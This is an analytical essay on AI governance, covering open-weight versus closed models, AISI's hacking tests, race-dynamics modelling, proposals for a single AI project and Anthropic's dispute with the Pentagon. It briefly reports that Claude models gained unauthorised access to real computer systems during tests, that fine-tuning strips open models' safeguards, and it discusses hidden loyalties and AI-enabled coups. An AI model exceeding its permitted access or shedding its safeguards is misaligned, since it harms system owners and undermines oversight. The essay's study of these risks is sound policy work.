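When a university pays for access to a closed model, the developer can raise the price, change the model without warning, keep records of what the researchers ask or close their account. If the university downloads an open-weight model instead, it can run the same version for years, keep its data to itself and adapt the model to its own work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, acknowledged these benefits in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, although it was writing about the dangers of such models.

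Published weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. An auditor can test a closed model only through the company's service, and the company may have changed the model by the time someone tries to repeat the test. With the weights, the auditor can study the model's internal workings, and others can repeat the test on an identical copy. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, Heidy Khlaaf complained that independent experts could not evaluate the company's claims, which publishing the weights would have let them do.

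In October 2023, just before the first international summit on AI safety, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement defending openness in AI. Its signatories acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but said that people abuse proprietary technology too. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that tight control by a few companies is itself dangerous.

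In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed that researchers measure marginal risk, meaning the harm a published model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. Suppose criminals can already break into 20 of every 1,000 small firms, and a new open model would let them break into 26. The marginal risk is 6 break-ins per 1,000 firms. If firms also used the model to fix their own security weaknesses, and this prevented 8 break-ins, publishing it would have made them safer overall.

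Kapoor and colleagues found that most existing studies of open models had not fully compared their risks with those of existing technology. They judged the added risk to be low for automatically finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which people can make at home with an open image generator, without a company monitoring them.

The marginal risk test is harder to use when models keep improving. If each open model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, every release can pass while the total danger grows. Reviewers would also need to compare each model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do in 2023.

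Konwinski (2026) makes the argument about power most directly in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people develop biological weapons. But he thinks that centralising access in the name of safety lets "a handful of private companies" decide who can work at the frontier and which research is allowed. He has an interest in the outcome, because Databricks earns money from customers who use open models. His point still fits Forethought's worry about exclusive access, since a plotter with a uniquely capable model loses that advantage when someone publishes an equally good one.

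### Releases that nobody can reverse

AISI points out that developers cannot undo the publication of an open model, so if they find criminals using it, they cannot close their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. Seger, Dreksler, Moulange and colleagues therefore argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models might soon be too dangerous to publish, even though openness has served the software industry well.

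Openness has a good reputation in software partly because programmers can fix flaws. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, its makers can send a fix to every user within days, so publicising flaws tends to help defenders. Dario Amodei worries that biology is different. In Anthropic's statement of its position on open weights, he writes that sufficiently capable models may help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defences would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a possibility to be settled by rigorous testing before release.

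Yoshua Bengio has supported open science for most of his career and still favours open models below some level of danger. Above that level, he does not think a company should decide alone whether to release a model. This is an argument about power as well as safety. A developer that publishes a model that makes it easier to start an epidemic imposes the risk on everybody, and nobody can contest the decision afterwards. By the ethics critics' standard, publication can therefore be an unaccountable use of power, even though it also distributes power.

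Developers have few reliable ways to protect an open model from misuse. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo this with a little more training. Filters and monitoring work only while the developer or another company runs the model on its own servers. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open models. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not block help with offensive hacking.

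A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Researchers from EleutherAI and AISI tried this in 2025 with texts relevant to biological weapons. Later attempts to teach the subject were much less effective on their models than on models with ordinary safeguards. The models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The method is also less suited to preventing hacking, because a programmer needs much the same knowledge to fix a flaw as a criminal needs to exploit it.

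### Open models on rented machines

In the *Nature* article *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and Myers West (2024) argue that releasing a model's weights does little to reduce corporate power. They accept that an open model can be more transparent and that people can reuse and extend it. But the same companies still control the compute, the data, the paid labour behind the data and the main development tools. Meta, for example, created PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build their models, so it can easily bring other people's improvements into its own products. Companies also use the word "open" when they lobby against regulation, even for models whose training data they keep secret.

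The size of the best open models supports this argument. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Tech Policy Press. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 2,800 gigabytes and just fit in the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to 18 chips but lower the model's quality somewhat. Few schools, unions or local newspapers own that many, so they would rent them, most likely from a large cloud company. Smaller open models run on a laptop, so their users don't depend on anyone else's data centre.

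Users also depend on a developer to publish the next version. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open to some degree, but notes that companies keep changing their policies. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and published another model in 2025. Meta followed its open Llama models with the closed Muse Spark, which it promised to open later. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, while Alibaba moved the other way. A company cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, but an old model soon loses much of its value.

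Governments also have some control over future open models. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rules aim to make it harder for China to train its best models. They cannot remove published models from the internet, but they could reduce the number of new ones.

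So far, though, concentrated compute has not stopped smaller developers from catching up. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, released the previous August. Its compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. This counts against the strongest form of the argument from compute.

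That argument would partly hold if much of the progress came from distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Open developers would then depend on closed laboratories staying ahead of them, and would slow down if the laboratories prevented distillation. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling on a large scale.

### Divisions within each community

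Ethics critics' views on open weights vary with the harm they study. Mitchell works at Hugging Face, a company built on sharing models, whereas Whittaker and Myers West doubt that sharing does much to restrain the largest firms. Campaigners against fake sexual images have a reason to want limits on open weights, and critics of corporate secrecy may not share that reason.

Safety researchers are divided as well. Those who fear engineered viruses tend to oppose publishing very capable models, but those who study how models work internally need the weights, which few frontier developers will share. Some of the research by AISI's Model Transparency team depends on access to weights. EleutherAI and Goodfire, a company that develops methods for interpreting models, signed an industry letter defending open weights in July 2026.

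*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Seger called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. This does not necessarily contradict her 2023 paper, which concerned only the most capable models and also recognised that openness can spread influence over AI. Someone can believe that most models should be open and that a few should not. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields share a concern with transparency, but that does not settle which models should be open or who may decide.

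### How far open models lag behind

All of these arguments depend on how quickly open models match closed ones. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for 2026, which corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Individual scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 came out within three days of each other in April and scored about 152 and 158, but their plausible ranges overlap.

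The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, which relies on visual reasoning. Mozilla's own estimate in September was just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

AISI compared models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a person with some technical training could solve to ones for specialists with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

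In a longer test, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another Claude model seven months older than itself. The open models were much cheaper. One long run cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

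AISI concludes that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result reveals little about attacks on well-protected companies. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which may make them look slightly weaker than they are. Closed developers made an unusually large advance in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the comparison doesn't show whether open models will soon match those two models. In the later joint test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, so the gap may have widened again.

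Defenders of openness argue that because open models trail closed ones by only a few months, no company keeps a capability to itself for long. AISI instead treats the lag as the time hospitals and power companies have to prepare before criminals can use the same capability without safeguards. If a hospital needs six months to replace a vulnerable system and the lag is four, it is exposed for two months. Someone who fears a coup by an AI company could be less reassured than the defenders of openness, because a few months might be enough for one if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

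### The open letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 set off a political argument in the summer of 2026. It nearly matched the best American models on general tasks at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered measures against Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter defending open models. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

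The list includes Google, Amazon, OpenAI, SpaceX and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but also Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Palantir signed too, although ethics critics regularly target its software for armies, police forces and immigration authorities. No trade union, university or civil rights group is on the August list. Anthropic is the most prominent company missing.

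The signatories argue that open weights keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", because many organisations can build on the same model without being tied to one supplier. They accept that modified copies are hard to trace, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They warn that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", and that such models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute and to avoid "premature restrictions".

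The signatories' point about undetected failures is strong, and the ethics critics have made it for years. Their point about defenders is weaker, since closed models are better at hacking and a hospital's security staff can use one. The signatories also promise nothing, so OpenAI and Google can sign the letter and keep their best models closed. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the companies were sincere. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them machines, so these firms can gain from openness without losing control of anything.

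In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) applies the ethics critics' suspicion to the whole episode. He compares the letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement in which employees of AI companies asked for help in slowing down. He expects both documents to lead to a two-tier arrangement, in which businesses and public services everywhere adopt open models while a few companies keep the most advanced models and help write the rules for them. His prediction is plausible, but he undervalues wider access. A town that can run its own model and change suppliers has more bargaining power than one that can't, even if both need Nvidia's chips.

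The companies that prefer closed models also have interests. Max von Thun, of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many views on AI safety are sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper open rivals while they spend enormous sums. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, expects open development to encourage new ideas and protect academic research, but complains that narrow interests drive the debate on both sides. A company's interest is a reason to check its claims but does not make them false, and the rival companies here have opposing interests.

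Amodei replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he also objects to an American ban on Chinese models, arguing that it would not stop criminals, who "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

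The same test would affect open and closed models differently. A company can keep a dangerous model behind filters and show the tester that the filters work, but the tester of an open model has to assume that users will remove the safeguards. The same model could therefore pass if closed and fail if open. Someone who fears engineered viruses will think this is right. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules which penalise open models would favour closed ones and leave other countries to lead in open models. Stricter treatment of open models could be justified on safety grounds and still have these effects.

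The American government at first did the reverse of what Amodei wanted. In August the White House gave AI companies a plan for testing the most capable models before release, but the plan left out American open models, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a report by China's state news agency based on American press accounts. Developers would voluntarily submit closed models that showed the most advanced hacking abilities. The government might review open models later if their capabilities improved sharply. Leaving them out spares small developers a burden while open models are less capable, but it also means that officials first test the models that owners could still withdraw after release.

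By November the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The administration had not restricted the models. Some politicians fear that American companies will become dependent on China, a version of the ethics critics' argument about dependence. A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers depends on the developer much less than a customer of a closed service depends on its provider, but the company may still want the developer's next version.

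### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The site holds more than three million open models, and more than 200,000 companies use it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The purchase is relevant to the argument that open weights do not redistribute power, because the dominant designer of AI chips would own the main place where people find open models.

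Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would keep supporting every developer's models and other companies' chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Critics noted that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes a similar existing concern among French competition officials that the AI industry depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which makes changing suppliers costly.

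Huang resigned in November, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting chips to China. His successors may well honour the promises he made in a blog post, but those are much weaker than a condition that a regulator can enforce. In October, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, carried by NDTV, that the Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The sale had not closed, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

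Openness limits the damage Nvidia could do by behaving badly. Anyone can copy a published model to another site, and a developer who dislikes Nvidia's terms can publish elsewhere. An app store that controls what a phone will install has far more power than Nvidia would. But a small developer whose models run poorly or appear low in the search results on Hugging Face would struggle to attract customers from another site, because users go where other users are.

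### Staged release, vetted access and public AI

One compromise is staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps and looks for harm before going further. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A developer today could first offer a model through its own service, give early access to people who protect hospitals and power grids, and publish the weights some months later if tests went well.

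Seger and her co-authors recommended gradual release in 2023, and Amodei's demand for testing is compatible with it. Supporters of openness can accept a delay with an end date, though the signatories of the July letter would probably resist one that the government imposed. The main weakness of gradual release is that one developer's caution achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. The existing lag works as a kind of staged release, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the next step is safe.

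A second approach keeps the weights private but gives selected researchers deep access, including the ability to study a model's internal workings in a secure setting. This would satisfy much of the demand for scrutiny without releasing copies of the model. Ethics critics who want independent audits and safety researchers who want to look for hidden loyalties both have reasons to support it. A company that chose its own examiners could leave out its critics, but an independent body could choose them instead and protect their right to publish. Konwinski's complaint would remain, because a university whose staff may inspect a closed model still cannot run or adapt it without the owner's permission.

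Public AI goes further than open weights by having public institutions own the computers, the models or both. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that science and society need fully open source models. Weights alone do not show outsiders what a model learned from or how its makers trained it. Public institutions have shown they can build a fully open model. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its training data and code. It was well short of the frontier, but researchers can check what it was trained on, which they can't do with Kimi K3.

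Public computing has the widest support of the three. The signatories of the July letter ask for more compute for researchers, Fei-Fei Li has long campaigned for it, and California's CalCompute plan survived when more contentious parts of Wiener's first bill did not. The agreement is partly shallow. Nvidia can welcome a public cluster because the state will buy its chips, while the AI Now Institute would object if the money went to a commercial cloud. A public laboratory would still have to decide whether to publish a dangerous model. If it published, Bengio's worry would apply as much as it does to a company, and if it refused, the state would hold a capability that citizens lacked. Licensing raises the same question of who should have the power to refuse.

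### What evidence would change minds

The dispute over misuse is partly factual. Researchers could give one group of volunteers an open model without safeguards, give another group only the tools people already have, and compare how well they do at a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. For hacking, they would need to repeat AISI's network test with active defenders. If open models added little in these tests, the case for restricting them would be much weaker. If they let beginners do what previously took years of training, defenders of openness should accept limits on such models, whatever they think of the companies asking for those limits.

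Investigators could also record which models criminals use in real attacks, but this is hard because someone who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer. A lack of known attacks would therefore be weak evidence of safety. It would be easier to measure how long hospitals and other likely targets take to repair known weaknesses and compare that with the lag. A society that repaired its systems in two months could tolerate open models that would be too dangerous if repairs took a year.

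The useful evidence for the argument about power is economic. If open models weaken the large firms, those firms' prices and profit margins should fall when good open models appear, and customers should switch suppliers more often. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West would expect most of the money to go to the companies that own the chips and clouds, whichever model people use. Researchers could test this by finding out where businesses run their open models and what share of the cost goes to Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Falling model prices and rising chip rents fit their account but do not prove it.

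Better evidence won't settle how much danger people should accept in exchange for a wider spread of power. Evidence also takes time to collect, and releasing a model too early is harder to correct than waiting too long, because a developer cannot take back a published model. This favours waiting when a model might be very dangerous and nobody has tested it properly. But if the companies that profit from closed models also decide when the evidence is good enough, the delay can easily become permanent.

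## The dispute over central oversight and a single AI project

If some models are too dangerous to publish, somebody needs the power to hold them back. Some safety researchers would let a public office refuse permission for a model. Others would replace the competing laboratories with one government-controlled project. Researchers who fear an AI-enabled coup mostly dislike the idea of a single project, because whoever controlled it could use it to rule. Ethics critics object that governments already use AI for surveillance and war.

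### Why fewer developers might be safer

A company that tests a model for six months may lose customers to one that tests for a month, so each company tests less than it would without rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it considers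 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its precautions, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se whenever it wins in a rival's place, for an expected gain of εse/µ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and the added risk of disaster in those wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

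With µ = 1, the formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

The five teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.2. A team that cut its level to 0.19 would be one percentage point more likely to win. Each extra win is worth 0.2 to it, so it would gain 0.002. It would also lose 0.002, because it already wins one race in five and would be one percentage point more likely to spoil that win. It therefore has no reason to change.

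For a given µ, the risk depends only on the enmity between teams (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), so halving either has the same effect. Suppose three American laboratories and one Chinese laboratory race with an enmity of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk. If the American laboratories merged, there would be two teams and no risk. But if the merger persuaded each country that the other was building a weapon, and enmity rose to 1, the risk would return to 50%.

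Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. When two teams with an enmity of 1 can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. Adding teams also raises the risk in this case. It can lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a large field is less likely to have a weak winner. With an enmity of 0.5, however, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%.

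Economists have since built more detailed models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. Openness between rivals may therefore help when they are trying to keep an agreement but hurt when they are running a single race to the finish.

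The 2013 model does not address the dispute over power. In the model, disasters happen only because teams skimp on precautions, so a team with no rivals would be completely safe. A real project, even without rivals, might build a dangerous system because nobody knew how to control it. The model also leaves out the public, so a team that used a perfectly obedient AI to abolish elections would count as a success. The model supports the claim that rivalry can erode caution, but not the claim that a monopoly would be good for anyone outside it.

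A separate argument is that having more developers makes a bad judgement more likely. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe. If two developers decide independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is just under 10%, and with ten it is 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies it to AI and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could afford to train a frontier model, though, so the number relevant to this argument is much smaller.

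### From licences to a worldwide monopoly

Licensing centralises the least, since private companies would keep building models but a regulator could refuse permission. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues argued that ordinary product rules would come too late for the most capable models, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly once someone leaks or copies them. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report large training runs, and a regulator with power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Anderljung's co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Sam Altman had already asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable systems.

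The United States had no such law in 2026, but its government still restricted access to two commercial models. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its new Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic turned both off for every customer, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. For 18 days, an executive department had in effect withdrawn permission for the models, without a licensing law to define its grounds or the company's right of appeal. Supporters of licensing can fairly argue that governments will use such powers anyway and that a statute would at least limit them.

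A "CERN for AI" would be a public laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, which is run by its member states, does no military work and publishes its results. Some supporters want scientists to study AI safety there while companies carry on as before. Others want the laboratory to replace the companies. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a €20 billion plan to build large computing centres with private partners to CERN. That plan is more like California's CalCompute than a joint project to build frontier models.

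In a national project, the government would merge the leading laboratories or take control of them, as the United States did with nuclear research in the Manhattan Project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI in November 2024. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared with the Manhattan Project. However, it offers scientists shared AI tools and leaves frontier development to companies. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had also agreed to use products from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

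The most centralised proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI development that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. Its member states would ban all other development of advanced AI, and the consortium would work on it in a secure facility and share the benefits. Narrower AI would stay legal. The ban would end the race, but only if states could detect secret projects and agree on what counted as advanced.

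A single AI project was still only a proposal in 2026. That January, Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, which came mostly from a line of research it no longer planned to pursue. Its researchers had compared projects led by the United Nations, one government, private companies or a coalition of countries. They were interested in what Forethought calls the "Intelsat model", after the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. Intelsat ran communications satellites commercially and weighted votes by investment. The United States could accept this because it held most of the votes at the start. A US-led AI project with this structure might appeal to the US government for the same reason, but other members would depend on American restraint.

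### The case against a central authority

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, criticised the licensing proposal in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that people can use a general model, like a computer, for almost anything, so a regulator cannot guarantee that it is safe without controlling what people do with it. He thought licensing would probably give a few approved companies full access to powerful models and everyone else a restricted version. Those companies would gain power over the public, and other people would try to steal or seize what they had. Howard proposed regulating harmful uses of models instead of their development.

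Rules can entrench large firms because fixed compliance costs are a larger burden on small ones. If a licence costs $20 million, the cost of a $1 billion training run rises by 2%, but the cost of a $20 million run doubles. The usual response is to exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did with its cost threshold, and most large firms opposed that bill anyway. But developers keep getting more out of the same computation, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. A regulator would eventually have to either lower the threshold, so that smaller developers needed licences too, or leave capable models unexamined.

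Howard's alternative also leaves a gap. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, during cybersecurity tests according to the news agency Anadolu. A rule about what customers may do with a model would not have applied, because the developer was still testing it. Rules on development could cover such cases, and not all of them need to be licences. A duty to isolate risky tests, backed by liability, would apply to a small company without requiring it to ask permission.

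Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society should prepare for misuse and accidents by strengthening its defences, much as email providers block fraudulent messages whoever writes them. They argue that limiting AI to a few organisations would make society less resilient. If most hospitals and banks used one approved model, a single flaw could affect all of them. Defenders would also have less experience of capable AI, so they would be badly prepared when someone leaked a model or trained one in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the restrictions would hold, since the knowledge needed to train models is widespread.

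Their case depends on having time to find and repair weaknesses. They expect AI to change the economy over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. A safety researcher who expects AI to automate AI research within a few years will think that some failures would come too quickly to repair. But the two positions overlap more than their advocates tend to admit. A government could pay for better defences in hospitals and also inspect the few largest training runs without limiting the number of developers.

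The objection about power comes from inside the safety community. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) considered what would happen if Western governments merged their AGI developers into one. A single project would end the race between Western companies and give spies fewer targets. It could also pool everyone's compute and widen the West's lead over China, which might allow the West to slow down. But China might respond by speeding up, and bureaucracy and less variety in research could shrink or eliminate the lead. Some readers saw this inefficiency as a reason to favour a single project, since slower progress would leave more time for safety.

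These gains are uncertain, but a single project would predictably concentrate power. Today the US government can check what a company does, and companies can compare their rivals' claims with their own results. If the government owned the only developer, no other organisation would have equally capable AI to help it discover a hidden loyalty or resist an illegal order. The essay, which Forethought published as a rough research note, describes it as very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall. Its tentative guess is that centralising would be bad, because of the concentration of power. It recommends working to make either arrangement safer rather than to bring about a single project.

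Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without anyone planning it, if AI improved itself fast enough to leave every rival far behind. An international consortium would be better than a single country in that position because more governments would have a say. But it would also have banned every competitor by treaty, so people who objected to its decisions could not turn to another developer or move to a country outside its reach.

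Supporters of a single project reply that competition can also concentrate power. If one private laboratory won the race, its chief executive would hold the same capability with fewer legal duties than a minister. This is a good reason to prefer a democratic government to an unchecked company, but it depends on the race having one clear winner. In 2026 several laboratories were close together in the race, and merging them would have created the monopoly that supporters of a single project feared.

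Ethics critics focus more on what the state would do with the technology than on whether it could win such a race. Public ownership would give the best models to the agencies that run prisons, borders and armies, often under secrecy laws that prevent outside scrutiny. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, technology workers urge Google, Microsoft and Amazon to refuse the Pentagon's demands and to disclose their contracts with the agencies that carry out Trump's deportations. For these workers, a national project would mean that the government, the main customer they object to, also owned the technology.

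A defender of public control can answer that police and armies will obtain AI no matter who builds it, and that a legislature can supervise a public laboratory more easily than a set of private contracts. This argument is persuasive where the legislature has the will and the security clearance to supervise the laboratory, and much depends on whether anyone can refuse the executive branch's demands.

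### Anthropic against the Department of Defense

A dispute that began in late 2025 put Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, on opposite sides of this question. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models for national security work under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal warfare without human control. The terms permitted offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically or see how the military used the model.

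In the autumn of 2025 the Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company to agree within three days. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry in the national interest, to force it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic's chief executive objected that the threats were contradictory because they implied that the company was dangerous but its product was essential.

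The Pentagon held that elected and appointed officials, rather than companies, decide how the armed forces operate within the law. According to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026), Pentagon officials denied that the fight was about surveillance or lethal weapons. The radio station WFMD reported that their spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Department had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

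Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, answered that legality was not enough, because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records, each of which reveals little, into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, because he thought today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone, but that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. He accepted that the Department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

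On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government's lawyers had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against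 government critics". She also agreed that the Department could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

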